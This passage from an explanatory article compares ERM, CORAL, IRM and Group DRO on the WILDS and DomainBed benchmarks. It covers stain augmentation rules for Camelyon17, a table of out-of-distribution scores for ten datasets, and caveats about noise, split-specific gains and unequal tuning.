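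The rule exists because earlier research had identified staining as the main difference between these hospitals, and colour augmentation had closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on a dataset made from the same slides. Without separate tracks, methods that deal only with stain would probably have ranked highest. Koh and colleagues wanted the first track to test whether a general method could learn from three hospitals' data to handle another hospital's stain.

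A hospital choosing a detector has no reason to care about this distinction and should use colour augmentation if it makes the detector more accurate. The first track is useful for studying training methods, but its winner may not be the best detector available. DomainBed takes the opposite approach and makes random colour changes part of the standard training for every method, including ERM, on all its datasets except the two based on handwritten digits. "ERM" therefore refers to different training procedures in the two benchmarks.

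Similar rules apply elsewhere in WILDS. The main leaderboard is for methods that use the standard networks and no outside data, and a separate one covers new architectures and extra pretraining. On iWildCam, researchers may use MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on a large outside dataset, but Koh and colleagues list those results separately.

Stronger pretrained models make the first track less relevant to practice. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, stain augmentation raised accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital by only 1.1 points, from a baseline of 96.0%.

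The ranking of ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO at that hospital comes from networks trained from scratch. With CLIP, no method could beat ERM by more than 4 points. CORAL could still fall behind ERM, but testing that would require new training runs. The leaderboard is no longer actively maintained, so it is a poor guide to how the four methods compare on current models.

### Better, suited to the split, or undecided

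The table gives the original out-of-distribution scores for all ten WILDS datasets. PovertyMap's score is a correlation, and the others are percentages. In Py150, a model completes Python code from software projects that it has not seen.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
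| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM has the highest score on eight of the ten datasets, but that count doesn't distinguish ties from clear wins. On GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, the published standard deviations are too large to distinguish any other method from ERM. CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam is also inconclusive, because its interval is about ±3.2 over three runs and ERM scored slightly higher on the validation cameras (37.4 against 37.0).

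Some differences are clear but may apply only to a particular split. ERM clearly beat CORAL at one Camelyon17 hospital but not at the other. Group DRO's 14-point lead over ERM on CivilComments is also too large to be noise, but the aim there is to protect groups that all occur in training, so the lead is no reason to expect Group DRO to do well at new hospitals. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM in CivilComments, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their code sampling more comments from the minority group. A researcher would have to compare both methods with ERM trained on the same sample to find out whether the penalties contributed anything.

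A claim that one method is better in general requires a lead across different datasets, with equal tuning effort. The strongest candidate in the table is ERM's lead over Group DRO, with higher scores on nine of the ten datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, a result at least this one-sided would happen about 2% of the time. The exception is CivilComments, the only dataset that is purely a subpopulation shift.

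But Koh and colleagues did not tune the methods equally, since they mostly chose settings for ERM and reused them for Group DRO. In DomainBed, each method had its own search over 20 combinations of settings. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM beat Group DRO by an average of 1.5 points, about 1.1 of which came from one dataset, DomainNet.
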